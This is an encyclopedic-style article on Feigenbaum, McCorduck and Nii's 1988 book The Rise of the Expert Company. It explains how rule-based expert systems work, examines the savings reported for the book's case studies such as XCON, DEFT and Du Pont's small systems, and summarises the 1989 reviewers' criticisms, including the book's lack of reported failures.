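# The Rise of the Expert Company (1988) by Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii: Its Case Studies, Claims and Later Record

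## The book, its authors and the technology it describes

*The Rise of the Expert Company* is a 1988 business book by the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and H. Penny Nii and the writer Pamela McCorduck. It is about expert systems, which are programs that give advice or make decisions in a narrow field by applying knowledge their builders got from human specialists. Times Books published it in New York and Macmillan in London. Tom Peters, co-author of the management bestseller *In Search of Excellence*, wrote the foreword. The book has fourteen chapters and an appendix in which Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the field, lists expert systems in use. The subtitle links artificial intelligence to "higher productivity and profits", but a Los Angeles Times notice of October 1988 printed a version with "huge profits" in it.

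*The Rise of the Expert Company* argues that a company's know-how is an asset, and that much of it is held by a few specialists. Expert systems let the company put that knowledge into software and use it wherever the work happens. Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii predict that companies that do this well will gain a large advantage over competitors that don't, and they think the same holds for nations.

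*The Rise of the Expert Company* presents as evidence case studies of more than twenty organisations, most of them in the United States and Japan. According to Peter Russo's 1989 review in *Book Reviews*, these companies took a risk and raised their productivity by a factor of about ten. Russo writes that each case starts from a business problem, introduces an expert system as the response, and then measures the result against the company's own objectives, with far less emphasis on technical theory. Rod Cuff, in a 1989 review also in *Book Reviews*, found mostly stories about people, above all the "champions", the book's word for employees or executives who push an expert system through a company's resistance.

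Judging the book's case studies requires checking whether the profiled systems paid for themselves, whether they were typical of what companies were building, and whether they lasted. These are separate questions, because a system that saved a lot of money in 1987 could still have been a rare exception, or have been out of use five years later.

### The authors and their commercial interests

Feigenbaum had taught at Stanford since 1965 and chaired its computer science department from 1976 to 1981. Nils Nilsson, who interviewed him for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), introduced him as the man known as "the father of expert systems". Feigenbaum also had some background in business. He earned his doctorate at a school of industrial administration, under the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, and the first paper he gave at a scientific conference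 described a simulation of how two companies set the price of tin cans.

Nii built expert systems. In the 1970s she was chief engineer of a classified project to identify Soviet submarines from underwater recordings. She then turned the general part of the project's software into a package called AGE, to which other people could add their own knowledge. McCorduck had written a history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think* (1979).

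Feigenbaum and McCorduck had already written one book together. *The Fifth Generation* (1983) warned Americans about a Japanese national programme to build computers for artificial intelligence, which Japan's government had decided to launch in 1981 and which had barely begun when the book appeared. The book's tone was urgent and at times scornful. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted its complaint that most American intellectuals "live in a dream world, irresponsible and whimsical", with no idea of what was happening in computing. The 1988 book still discusses the race between nations, but it is mainly about companies and reports on systems that already existed.

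Feigenbaum had a commercial stake in the subject. One of his Stanford projects had produced programs for searching genetic sequences, and hundreds of biologists soon used them. In September 1980 he and three colleagues, Douglas Brutlag, Laurence Kedes and Peter Friedland, incorporated IntelliGenetics to sell this kind of software. The company history *IntelliCorp Inc* records that biology alone had brought in slightly more than $100,000 of revenue by 1982, against a net loss of more than $500,000. In 1983 the company released KEE, a general-purpose tool for building expert systems in commerce and industry, and sold shares to the public at $6 each. A year later it changed its name to IntelliCorp. Feigenbaum had meanwhile co-founded a second firm, Teknowledge, in July 1981 with a group of computer scientists from Stanford, MIT and the Rand Corporation. The participant list for the Computer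 History Museum's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Meeting* (2019), a gathering of industry veterans, gave these two companies as his affiliations.

*Edward Feigenbaum's CV* lists him as chairman of Teknowledge's board only in 1981 and 1982. It lists a seat on IntelliCorp's board and the chair of its scientific advisory board from 1984 to 1992. He also sat on the board of the computer maker Sperry from 1983 to 1986. So when the book came out, telling executives that they should be building expert systems, Feigenbaum held posts at IntelliCorp, a tool vendor, meaning a company that sells software for building them. Tool vendors were already in trouble by then, which gave them more reason to want new customers.

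This is a reason to give extra weight to figures from people with nothing to sell, though it does not make the savings in the case studies wrong. Neither Russo nor Cuff mentions Feigenbaum's companies, although Cuff discloses that his own employer appears in the book.

### How an expert system works

A knowledge engineer, the person who turns a specialist's know-how into a form that a program can use, begins by interviewing the specialist and going through cases. Asking about a particular decision, or showing the specialist a bad one, tends to be more productive than asking for general principles. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that in the 1960s his team deliberately showed Carl Djerassi, a leading chemist, poor results from their program. When Djerassi called them stupid, they asked what he knew about the subject that they did not.

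The knowledge engineer then writes the answers down, mostly as if-then rules, and these rules make up the knowledge base. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a case. Here is an invented illustration, a tiny expert system that advises the operator of a noisy pump in a factory. Its knowledge base has four rules:

1. If the pump is noisy and the outlet pressure is unsteady, then the pump is short of liquid.
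2. If the pump is short of liquid and nobody has changed the inlet filter for 90 days, then the filter is probably clogged.
3. If the filter is probably clogged and the production line can stop, then advise: stop the line and change the filter now.
4. If the filter is probably clogged and the production line cannot stop, then advise: slow the pump and change the filter at the end of the shift.

The operator enters four facts: the pump is noisy, the pressure is unsteady, the last filter change was 120 days ago, and the line cannot stop. The engine compares these facts with the "if" part of each rule. Only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds its conclusion, that the pump is short of liquid, to the list of facts. Now rule 2 matches, and the engine adds that the filter is clogged. Rule 3 does not match because the line cannot stop. Rule 4 matches, and the program prints its advice to slow the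 pump and wait for the end of the shift.

The engine got from a noisy pump to that advice by chaining, using the conclusion of one rule as a condition of the next, since no single rule connects the two. It can also chain backwards, in which case it starts from a possible piece of advice, looks for the rules that would support it, and prompts the operator only for the facts those rules require. Because the engine records the rules it uses, the program can show its reasoning. An operator who asks why the filter might be at fault sees rules 2 and 1 and the facts that triggered them. A specialist who disagrees can point to the faulty rule. If 90 days proves too long, the knowledge engineer can change that one number without changing the engine.

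The same example shows how such a program can go wrong. Suppose the filter is clean and air is leaking into the pipe in front of the pump. The pump is still noisy, the pressure is unsteady, and 120 days have passed, so the engine runs through the same chain and recommends a filter change that won't help. No rule mentions air leaks, and nothing in the knowledge base indicates that they are missing. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, considered this a common problem in the kind of system that companies were building. They wrote that these systems mostly run on "canned problem-solving tactics rather than first principles", focus sharply on a single task, and often don't state the limits of their knowledge. Their example was Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections and prescribing treatment, whose rules link symptoms to diseases. A doctor can use physiology to reason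 about an unusual case, but Mycin had only its rules.

### Why knowledge mattered more than inference

Feigenbaum's central idea was that such a program's performance comes from its knowledge base, and that the method of inference can be quite ordinary. He drew this idea from DENDRAL, a program he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began at Stanford in the 1960s, with Djerassi as the expert. DENDRAL was designed to work out a molecule's structure from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule up.

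The program used generate and test, a method Feigenbaum himself called "vanilla". An algorithm by Lederberg listed every structure that the formula allowed, each exactly once. Rules from chemistry then shortened the list. One rule excluded any structure with two oxygen atoms bonded to each other, since such compounds are unstable, and a single rule of this kind could remove a whole branch of candidates. The program then predicted the spectrum of each remaining structure and compared it with the real one. The chemist received a handful of candidates out of what might have been millions.

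From about 1966 to early 1968 the team kept adding Djerassi's knowledge, one class of compounds after another. The answers kept improving, though the search method stayed much the same. Feigenbaum wrote this up for a workshop in Edinburgh, and he has summarised the message ever since as "in the knowledge lies the power". This idea went against the usual approach in the field. The General Problem Solver, a celebrated program by Simon and Allen Newell, relied mainly on general reasoning and held, by Feigenbaum's rough recollection, perhaps two dozen facts about a given domain.

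This appealed to a business audience because, if an ordinary inference engine was good enough, a vendor could write one and sell it many times. A commercial tool, or shell, was an inference engine with an empty knowledge base for the customer to fill. KEE was a product of this general kind, and Nii's AGE had been a forerunner in research. The knowledge was scarce, but the customer already employed people who had it. A bank or a steelmaker could therefore build a system with a shell, a knowledge engineer and some of a specialist's time, without a breakthrough in artificial intelligence. Once one department had a working system, the next could use the same method with different rules.

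The DENDRAL experiments varied the knowledge and held the search roughly constant, so they are good evidence that knowledge was the bottleneck in that program, but they don't show that the choice of method never matters. Feigenbaum's next big project suggests that it does. When his group took on the submarine recordings, he tried generate and test again, but it failed because nobody could list all the possible submarines in all the possible places. The team had to borrow a different design, called a blackboard, from a speech-recognition project at Carnegie Mellon. A blackboard is a shared workspace where the program builds up guesses at several levels at once, from single lines in the sound spectrum up to whole fleets, and uses the guesses at each level to support or correct those at the others. The design worked very well, to Feigenbaum's surprise, and AGE made it available for other uses.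 But a customer with an empty shell still couldn't be sure that its engine would suit the problem.

The recipe also depends on specialists being able to put what they know into words. A long tradition in philosophy holds that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot state it. Feigenbaum rejects this: "I am not at all a believer in this thing called tacit knowledge." He says people may not notice that they are using a piece of knowledge, but a good interviewer can get them to state it by taking them through specific situations. DENDRAL supports his view, though it was a favourable case. Djerassi had produced a large handbook of mass spectrometry, so he must have already put a good part of his knowledge into something close to written form before anyone interviewed him. A credit manager or a furnace operator is less likely to have written about their work.

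Even in this favourable case, getting the knowledge out of experts took years. Feigenbaum's group tried to avoid the interviews with another program, Meta-DENDRAL, designed to derive the rules of mass spectrometry directly from thousands of spectra. It succeeded for one narrow class of compounds, the ketoandrostanes, and the new rules were good enough to publish in a chemistry journal. Feigenbaum thought more work would follow, but only the researcher Tom Mitchell took it further, with a more general version. In 2007 Feigenbaum still called the lack of follow-up "a tremendous disappointment". Companies that wanted an expert system in the 1980s mostly had to interview experts to write its rules one by one, then update them as the business changed.

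## The companies profiled and the savings they reported

Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii group most of their cases by the kind of benefit that the expert system brought:

| Benefit | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Lower costs and better quality | IBM; the machinery and chemicals maker FMC; Toyota; the British National Health Service |
| More consistent decisions | American Express; the insurer Nippon Life; Sanwa Bank |
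| Keeping expertise and selling it | Nippon-Kokan Steel; the property company Lend Lease; the oilfield-services company Schlumberger; Westinghouse |
| New business | Texas Instruments; the accounting and consulting firm Arthur Andersen; Fujitsu |
| More choice for customers | Digital Equipment; the truck maker Navistar |
| Innovation | Canon; the construction company Kajima |

The aircraft maker Northrop has a chapter to itself. Nii's handwritten notes for the book, *Working Smarter* (1986), continue into 1987. Much of the research therefore dates from those two years. Most of the systems described below were new at the time, and only Digital's had a record of several years.

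Before the book came out, Feigenbaum told Time for its 1988 article *Putting Knowledge to Work* that every system he and his coauthors had looked at raised productivity more than tenfold. He compared the change to going from a car to a jet plane. Productivity normally means output per worker or per hour, but the best-known figures from the cases measure other things, such as dollars saved, return on money spent, or errors avoided. These figures can be very large even when the productivity gain is small. For example, a $50,000 program that saves 1 percent of a $500 million payroll earns back its cost a hundred times in a year, while the staff become about 1 percent more productive.

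### American Express: the Authorizer's Assistant

Computers at American Express approved most card purchases automatically. The rest went to authorizers, employees who decided whether to approve them. Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a purchase typically went to an authorizer when the cardholder had not yet paid any earlier charges, or when the size or frequency of purchases suggested fraud.

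To help with these decisions, the Authorizer's Assistant retrieved the cardholder's past transactions and other data, and it could suggest polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by telephone. It then assessed the cardholder's creditworthiness and recommended whether to approve or decline. Another screen summarised the conclusions behind the assessment, each with a short description of the company policy that justified it. The knowledge base came from experienced authorizers.

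The Los Angeles Times notice of the book describes computers that analyse the past week's spending and decide within a second. But in Kingston's more detailed account, the program advises a person, who makes the decision.

In validation tests the program handled 96.5 percent of transactions correctly, against an average of 85 percent for human authorizers, so it made about a quarter as many errors. It was also much faster on most transactions. Kingston doesn't explain what counted as correct. If the standard was the judgment of the senior authorizers who supplied the rules, the program had a built-in advantage over their average colleagues. But American Express may have wanted exactly that, since it would gain a lot if its ordinary authorizers decided as well as its best ones. In the acknowledgements, Kingston thanks an employee of Inference Corporation, whose software tool American Express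 used, so the test figures may well come from the vendor.

According to Kingston, the program couldn't draw any conclusion from the name of the shop or restaurant, or make allowances for a cardholder with a family emergency.

American Express began with a pilot, partly to prove that artificial intelligence had a place in the company. The developers used ART, a tool from Inference, on a Lisp machine, an expensive computer built to run the AI programming language Lisp. The company's credit policy changed several times while they worked, and Kingston considers the ease of updating the program for such changes one of the advantages of this kind of tool. Once the pilot had made the business case, management paid for a full version that worked with the company's IBM mainframes. It went into full use for American personal and gold cards in 1988, the year the book appeared, so the test results are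 little evidence of how the program performed in years of daily work.

According to a later article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, written after the summer of 1992, the system did the work of 700 authorizers and saved tens of millions of dollars. If the savings were $20 million a year, that would be about $29,000 per authorizer, so wages alone could account for them. The 700 figure may not represent layoffs, because a company with a growing card business could have saved the same money by hiring fewer people. The article also mentions an earlier AI project at American Express that was too broad in scope and was abandoned amid "bad politics and charges of vendor over-promising". A full account of what the technology cost American Express would include that project.

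### Digital Equipment: XCON

By 1988, XCON was the usual example of a commercial expert system. Cuff imagines sceptics asking what other examples there were besides XCON and Schlumberger's Dipmeter Advisor.

Digital's customers ordered their VAX computers part by part, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors at Digital checked each order for these mistakes and wrote instructions for assembling the machine. They became a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the job failed. In 1978 the company began working with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote a program called R1. Digital called it XCON, short for Expert Configurer.

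The program took a customer's order as input. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes the output as a list of any substitutions and additions the order needed, plus diagrams showing how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. To give an invented example, a rule might add a cable if the order included a disk drive but no cable for it.

The program used a method that McDermott (1980), in *R1*, calls Match, which differs from DENDRAL's generate and test. It compared the current state of the order with its rules, and the rule that fitted determined the next step. It built one acceptable configuration without having to explore several. This suits a task in which a good engineer nearly always knows what to do next and any working configuration is good enough.

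McDermott says Digital's manufacturing organisation began using the program regularly in January 1980, whereas Time says it went on line in 1981. Time also describes it as an aid for salesmen choosing among tens of thousands of parts, which better fits XSEL, a companion program Digital built for its sales staff. The two programs explain why the book lists Digital under customer choice, since a company that can check unusual orders reliably can accept more of them.

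Time reports a gain of $25 million a year but names no source. The estimate rests on three effects: Digital gave away fewer parts to make up for technicians' errors, it assembled machines faster, and its customers were more satisfied. The first two figures could come from company accounts, but somebody must have estimated a dollar value for the third. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders, with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. At an average of roughly 12,000 orders a year, the saving is about $2,000 an order, or less if Digital was handling more orders by then. That amount is believable for a machine as expensive as a VAX.

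It is less clear whether the $25 million accounts for upkeep. XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987, and about half of them changed every year as Digital changed its products. So somebody had to write or revise about 3,000 rules a year, and test them, just to keep the program as good as it was.

### IBM: DEFT

IBM started late, putting a computer designer named Schorr in charge of artificial intelligence projects in 1984. He began looking for what he called "the low-hanging fruit" inside the company. The first result was DEFT (Diagnostic Expert-Final Test), which IBM began using in April 1986. IBM's factories tested the giant disk drives for its mainframe computers before shipping them, and when a drive had a problem in the final test, DEFT diagnosed the cause.

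According to Time, DEFT initially cost IBM about $100,000 and saved $12 million a year. At that rate it paid for itself in three days. The figures probably come from IBM, since Schorr is Time's main source on the company's projects. They are hard to compare because IBM later adapted DEFT for its service experts and for testing other equipment, and the $12 million may include savings from those versions while the $100,000 excludes the cost of developing them.

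Even if the reported figures were far off, and DEFT had really cost $1 million and saved only $4 million a year, it would still have returned four times its cost in the first year. But the case can't show how well a typical IBM project did, because Schorr had deliberately gone for the easiest gains first. Cuff, who worked at IBM's scientific centre in Britain, wrote that some prototypes started within the company had never scaled up or found a profitable use.

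### Du Pont: many small systems

The chemical company Du Pont took a different approach and had ordinary employees build their own systems. Ed Mahler, its program director for artificial intelligence, championed the method and explained it in an April 1987 telephone interview for a paper by Rounds, *Small Tailored Expert Systems for Private Companies*. His group gave two-day courses to employees who already used personal computers, teaching them the basics of expert systems and how to use one of a few inexpensive shells. The employees then looked for suitable problems in their own work and wrote small programs to deal with them.

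Du Pont's applications handled a variety of tasks. In each case, an employee wrote down as rules some of the experience, their own or a colleague's, that they had been relying on. The training courses started in October 1985. By April 1987 Du Pont had trained about 800 people and was adding about 50 a week, and Mahler said the trainees had written hundreds of simple applications.

Two statements from the book, both quoted by Cuff, describe the savings. A Du Pont executive says that the company's seventy systems in routine use have on average returned seven times the money spent on them. A paragraph later, the book says that a typical system takes one man-month to build and saves $100,000 a year. Together they give:

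- 70 systems × $100,000 = $7 million saved a year
- $7 million ÷ 7 = $1 million spent
- $1 million ÷ 70 = about $14,000 spent on each system

This counts one year of savings. If the sevenfold return covered two years, each system would have cost about $29,000. Mahler told Rounds that the annual return was about 700 percent, which supports the one-year reading.

Rounds also reports that Du Pont counted only the cost of training as its investment. The employees already had computers, and the company had a site licence for the software. A total of $1 million spread over 800 trainees is $1,250 each, a reasonable price for a two-day course. But in that case the calculation may leave out the man-month that each system took. If a month of an employee's time cost $8,000, each system would cost about $22,000, and the first-year return would fall from seven times to about four and a half, which would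 still be excellent.

*The rise of the expert company (3)*, another of the 1989 reviews, credits Du Pont with a larger number of systems, more than 200, but a surprisingly small estimated return of some $10 million over the past four years. If each system saved $100,000 a year, 200 would save $20 million annually.

The simplest way to reconcile the two is to assume that most of the 200 systems were new. At the claimed rate, $10 million is the saving from 100 systems running for a year each. Suppose Du Pont had an average of 5 systems in use during the first year of the courses and 35 during the second, and that the number then rose quickly from 70 to 200, averaging 120 over the next six months. The total savings would be:

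- first year: 5 × $100,000 = $0.5 million
- second year: 35 × $100,000 = $3.5 million
- next half year: 120 × $50,000 = $6 million

That makes $10 million by the spring of 1988. This growth path is invented, but it fits both counts, so the figures don't have to contradict each other.

The four-year figure is still hard to explain, because the courses had been running for only about two and a half years by then. Du Pont may have built some systems before the courses began. If the reviewer was instead counting up to 1989, the 200 systems would have had about another year to produce savings, and the average saving must have been well below $100,000. This is compatible with the book's word "typically", since a typical system's saving can differ from the average. The $10 million could also be net of costs, although at $14,000 a system, gross savings would be less than $3 million higher.

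None of these figures includes upkeep or failed attempts. Mahler spoke of hundreds of applications in April 1987, while the executive counted seventy in routine use. If the two statements date from about the same time, more than half of the programs that employees wrote were not in regular use, and the time spent writing those should also be subtracted from the savings. The figures also lack a baseline. A claim that a program saves $100,000 depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it, and at Du Pont the employee who built the program quite possibly made that estimate.

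Sales to outsiders are better evidence that small systems had value, since the buyers were spending their own money. Kingston describes a program by the British consultancy Robson Rhodes that advised employers on dismissing staff under British employment law. It took four man-months to build and had sold more than 100 copies by mid-1988.

Copying Du Pont was also harder than the two-day courses suggest. Rounds describes a similar effort at the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand, which gave an introductory talk to about 450 managers and then trained about 65 employees in two courses each. By the spring of 1987, these employees had finished two programs and had about a dozen in development. This count is early, since Ingersoll-Rand started about a year after Du Pont, but it doesn't suggest that the company was on its way to hundreds of systems.

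### Rabbits, buffaloes and the forecasts for 1990

The book sorts expert systems by size into rabbits, buffaloes and elephants. Du Pont's man-month programs were rabbits. According to the book, the United States had many buffaloes, while Europe had only a few systems, all rabbits. Elephants did not exist yet. The third review objects to measuring progress this way, because a large knowledge base may be "a question of rabbits dressed in a buffalo's clothing", meaning many small rule sets packaged together.

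Paul Harmon compiled the appendix to The Rise of the Expert Company. In a 1985 book that Rounds quotes, he and David King defined a small expert system as one with 100 to 500 rules that could run on a personal computer.

A system's size is a poor guide to its savings. XCON, with its thousands of rules, saved about $25 million, as much as 250 of Du Pont's small systems at the claimed $100,000 each. But DEFT saved about $12 million, as much as 120 of those small systems, and cost only about as much to build as seven. How often a company faces the same decision probably matters more than size. IBM tested disk drives all day, whereas a program that a Du Pont engineer wrote for personal use might help only a few people.

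Schorr and Mahler, who ran the programs at IBM and Du Pont, both expected rapid growth when they spoke to Time in 1988. IBM had 50 systems running, and Schorr expected the number to double each year for the next few years, which would mean about 200 by 1990. Mahler said that Du Pont had 200 and would have 2,000 by 1990, which would require the number to more than triple each year. He expected this because the technology had become affordable and even the most sophisticated systems were now available on personal computers.

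Du Pont had enough people to build that many. Another 1,800 systems at a man-month each would have taken 150 man-years, which is not much when spread over the 2,500 or so employees the courses could train in a year. Finding 1,800 more problems worth $100,000 a year each would have been harder, since employees had presumably begun with the most obvious ones. If each system needed just two days of maintenance a month, maintaining all 2,000 would also have taken about 190 people working full time.

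## The book's general argument and the reviewers' objections

Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii generalize broadly from their cases. They promise that any company that acts can have a tenfold gain and that a determined champion can overcome resistance to the technology. They extend this promise to whole countries and predict that computers will eventually reason with knowledge on a far larger scale, for example in libraries.

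The fullest responses are four consecutive reviews in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, an academic journal, in 1989. Two of the reviewers worked in industry, Cuff at IBM and Russo at Boeing's computing arm in Seattle. The other two were academics. Geoffrey Trimble was a civil engineer at Loughborough, and Peter Hammond, who wrote *The rise of the expert company (3)*, worked in computing at the University of Birmingham. The reviewers from industry liked the book better than the academics did, and Russo, the only reviewer based in the United States, liked it best.

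### From successful cases to a general promise

Russo (1989), in *The rise of the expert company (4)*, accepts the promise of tenfold gains and writes that the case studies validate the book's thesis. He suggests that champions use the list of companies as a "warning shot across the bow of the corporate boardroom". Directors would learn that their competitors already have tenfold gains and are only beginning to learn the technology, so little time is left to catch up. He thinks every corporate executive in America should have to read the book. A review from November 1988 that Feigenbaum kept among his papers has a similarly approving headline, *Case studies validate 'power tools of mind'* (1988).

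Cuff also begins with "optimism and satisfaction", because the book supplied dozens of examples with which to answer the sceptics, from running steel furnaces to estimating the cost of a building. He thought the field needed more documented examples like these, however simple the programs. He expected AI researchers to dismiss the book rather too readily. Robert A. Chalmers's review in their own magazine, AI Magazine (*Vol. 10 No. 2*, 1989), takes up less than a page, according to the bibliographic index dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 10*, but another book in the same issue got no more than a page either.

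Cuff's main complaint is that the book contains no failures. He wanted to know whose projects had gone badly and what others could learn from them. Feigenbaum had told a British computing newspaper that the authors wanted to include some negative stories but could find none. Cuff doubted that there were none to find. Much of the material came from interviews with successful knowledge engineers, experts and champions, and companies want to look good in a book like this.

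This is a serious gap, because an executive can't judge from success stories alone what to expect. Suppose that 100 companies in one industry each spend $100,000 on an expert system. Fifty systems work and save $1 million each, and the other fifty save nothing. Together the companies have spent $10 million and saved $50 million. In a second industry the costs are the same, but only five systems work. These companies have saved only $5 million, so on average they have lost half their money.

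An author who visits five successful companies can collect five true stories of tenfold returns whether most projects in the industry succeed or fail, so readers can't tell from the stories how common success is. Feigenbaum's claim of more than tenfold gains in every case makes the problem look worse. Real projects vary, so a sample with no gains below tenfold probably leaves out mediocre results as well as failures.

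Trimble (1989), in *The rise of the expert company (2)*, thought that failures were very common. He writes that for every system dealing with real problems, there are many that are "at best demonstrators", programs that show an idea can work but do no useful work themselves. He was tempted to put the number at 50, but admits that this would be hyperbole and gives no count.

Even with 50 demonstrators for each working system, the technology could be a good investment if demonstrators were cheap. If each cost a tenth as much as a finished system, the 50 would cost as much as five finished systems, and the one success would have to return six times its own cost to break even. A tenfold return would more than cover that. But if companies typically spent half the cost of a finished system before giving up, the success would have to return 26 times its cost. Judging the investment therefore requires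 knowing both how many failures there were and what they cost, and neither the book nor Trimble gives those figures.

American Express is a good test of Feigenbaum's reply, because it is one of the book's success stories and also had a failure. According to Harvey Newquist, who published an AI newsletter and wrote *AI at AmEx* for Dr. Dobb's, the abandoned project that came before the Authorizer's Assistant was K:Base, a 1984 program that was supposed to get the best value for money transferred between countries as exchange rates moved. Cuff found nothing about failed projects in the book, so K:Base evidently does not appear there as one. The authors may have asked about failures and heard nothing of it, since a company has little reason to mention an abandoned project to visiting writers.

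American Express also expected more failures. In late 1984 Louis Gerstner, who ran its charge-card and travel division, set up a fund for risky technology projects. The fund chose five of about 80 proposals, and the company still expected roughly half of the projects it funded to fail. This was a forecast for new technology in general, not a measured failure rate for expert systems.

It does suggest that the book could have reported failures and still recommended the technology. If half of a company's projects fail and the rest return ten times their cost, the company gets back five times what it spent, as in the first of the two industries above. Executives who read about the failures would have known that they needed enough money for several attempts.

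### Champions and the people who resisted them

Much of the book's practical advice is about technology insertion, which means getting a new technology into a company's everyday work. Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii recognise that nobody has a tested method for managing expert system projects, and they describe what worked for individual champions instead. By Russo's account, a champion should concentrate on the business problem, take the side of the people who will use the system, and keep talking to management.

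In the cases, champions also learn to talk about the bottom line and choose a first application that is visible and easy to understand. Sometimes they resort to an "end run" around whoever would say no. They can come from any level of the company, with or without much technical skill, and they often find allies in unexpected departments.

Russo compares these stories to the ones people tell in the hallways at AI conferences but seldom publish. He values them because they answer practical questions, such as how someone got management to agree. *Against the forces of corporate ignorance* (1989), the headline of another review in Feigenbaum's papers, also seems to favor the champions. Cuff enjoyed many of the stories too, but found that several, mostly in the second half of the book, amount to little.

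The book's lack of failed projects also weakens this advice. Cuff describes highly placed champions who protect an awkward first investment until it pays off spectacularly. A champion who protects a bad investment behaves the same way, but would not have appeared in the book because the investment never pays off. Readers therefore can't tell how much a champion improves a project's chances.

American Express's chairman, James Robinson, championed new technology and protected its funding from other departments that wanted the money. Even so, the company expected half of its projects to fail. According to Dr. Dobb's, the fund for these projects at first paid their whole cost, and some business units treated it as play money and chose less relevant projects. American Express then had the fund pay 40 percent, the unit that wanted the project another 40 percent, and a second unit with an interest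 in the result the remaining 20 percent. A project's champion therefore had to convince colleagues who would lose their own money if it failed.

Trimble's conditions for success ask for the same kind of discipline. He offers them tentatively, because he considers his own research unfinished:

- An executive with the authority to spend the money backs the system and knows who will use it and how.
- This executive has reasonable evidence that it will lead to better and quicker decisions, and that it will help people take all the relevant factors into account.
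- The users will understand how to use it, and the company introduces it in a way that doesn't threaten them.
- A cost-benefit study, done in advance, makes it reasonably certain that the system will be worth its cost.

Trimble also wants the executive to start from a problem and to welcome a solution that is only partly an expert system, or not one at all. This is harder for a champion, whose role in the book is to promote a particular technology. Russo's account of the book's advice also starts from the business problem, so the two reviewers agree on this point despite their different verdicts. Trimble called the book "disappointing stuff" because it reports everyone's enthusiasm without analysing the conditions in which the systems succeeded.

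He writes that readers don't learn three things about most of the systems: whether the program merely selects from a fixed set of outcomes, whether building it drew on existing expertise or involved new research into the subject, and whether a programmer could easily have written it as an ordinary algorithm.

The last of these matters most for the book's argument. The pump adviser described earlier has four rules, and any programmer could write it in a few lines of conventional code. If a company saved $100,000 a year with a program like that, the saving would come from automating the task, and the company might not have needed an expert system. XCON is a stronger case for the technology, since many earlier attempts to automate the same job at Digital had failed.

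Russo's one complaint is that Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii offer champions no way of winning over MIS departments, the central computing departments of the time. They report in case after case that these departments were hostile or slow to act, whereas they turn other difficulties, such as uncooperative experts and doubtful users, into opportunities.

Russo, who worked in corporate computing, thought champions of expert systems should treat the computing department as another customer. The department could use expert systems for its own tasks that depend on scarce knowledge and often hold up projects, such as writing code to test programs. Its staff could also use expert system shells to build quick prototypes of conventional software, which he said had already raised productivity at Texas Instruments and Andersen Consulting. A department that was always fighting budget cuts would have good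 reason to want such gains.

Russo calls his complaint minor, but it affects the biggest systems in the book. A Du Pont engineer could write a small program on a personal computer without help from the MIS department, but the full version of the Authorizer's Assistant had to work with American Express's mainframes, and its developers would not have got very far by bypassing the people in charge of them. Russo expected standalone expert systems to become parts of larger ones. He thought either knowledge engineers would have to learn systems analysis, the work of planning conventional business software, or systems analysts would have to learn knowledge engineering.

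### The race between nations

Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii rank the United States first in the race for artificial intelligence because of its technical strength and 20 years of Defense Department money. They rank Japan second, with a government that is coordinating a "knowledge industry", and the European Economic Community third, with smaller budgets but excellent leadership.

Hammond concedes that Europe's expert systems may be as few and as small as the book says, but objects that the authors hardly looked for them. He calls their single page on Britain "derisory". They rate the Alvey programme, a British government research effort in computing, as something of a success, but leave out the public funding that continued after it ended in 1988. Cuff adds that the book covers no European country except Britain.

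Hammond suspects that British reserve was hiding some larger systems. This is plausible, because a survey that relies on enthusiasts' stories will find more systems where people like to talk about their successes. But he has no count of his own, and calls for someone to publish one, "good or bad". His criticism makes the book's ranking less certain but gives no reason to reverse it.

Hammond agrees with some of what the book says about European bureaucracy. The authors complain about the complicated terms of ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology, and he repeats a rumour that one British university had spent tens of thousands of pounds just on applying. He also envies Japan, which had partly privatised its telephone company and put billions of dollars of the proceeds into a research institute, while British universities were short of money.

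The book's account of Japan's Fifth Generation project fits poorly with the idea of a national race. The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules as logical statements and the computer derives answers from them. Hammond points out that the authors credit Europe with inventing this method but also say it responded to the Japanese project "from a position of technical weakness".

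*The Rise of the Expert Company* also reports that the Japanese companies doing well with expert systems made little use of the national project's research. They were copying American Lisp machines, using American AI tools, and selling expert system shells modelled on American ones. Hammond doesn't dispute this, although he would have liked to hear a Japanese response. If the account is right, the national project, which Feigenbaum and McCorduck had warned about in 1983, was not the main reason for Japan's commercial success. Nor did an American lead in tools keep the benefits in America, since a Japanese steelmaker could buy the same tools as an American one.

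Hammond also says the book overstates its case when it treats knowledge as paramount and the method of inference as secondary. He accepts that the choice of programming language may not matter once a system is finished. But companies often want to extend a system after the first prototype, and the way it represents knowledge and draws conclusions can make changes easy or hard. Digital's experience with XCON supports this objection, since the company had to keep revising the system's rules. A customer who took the book's principle too literally might choose a shell that was fine for a demonstration and find two years later that it was hard to extend.

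Despite his irritation, Hammond admired the book's clear style and its portraits of determined people. He was inclined to recommend it to every European researcher, hoping it would annoy them into "furious and constructive activity".

### Computers that reason, and the workers they replace

The book's most distant prediction is that libraries will become "active, intelligent knowledge servers" that let people find and compare books by their ideas instead of their titles. The Los Angeles Times reviewer found such future applications the most striking part of the book, and called it a fine book and the first to show lay readers how artificial intelligence was being used in practice in the 1980s.

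The same reviewer considers the book's statement that "the hallmark of knowledge processing is reasoning by computer" misleading, because the systems it describes lack the abstraction and intuition that people use when they reason. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "reasoning". An inference engine that infers a clogged filter from a noisy pump does reason in the narrow sense of drawing conclusions from premises, but it cannot detect, as a good mechanic might, that its premises leave out air leaks.

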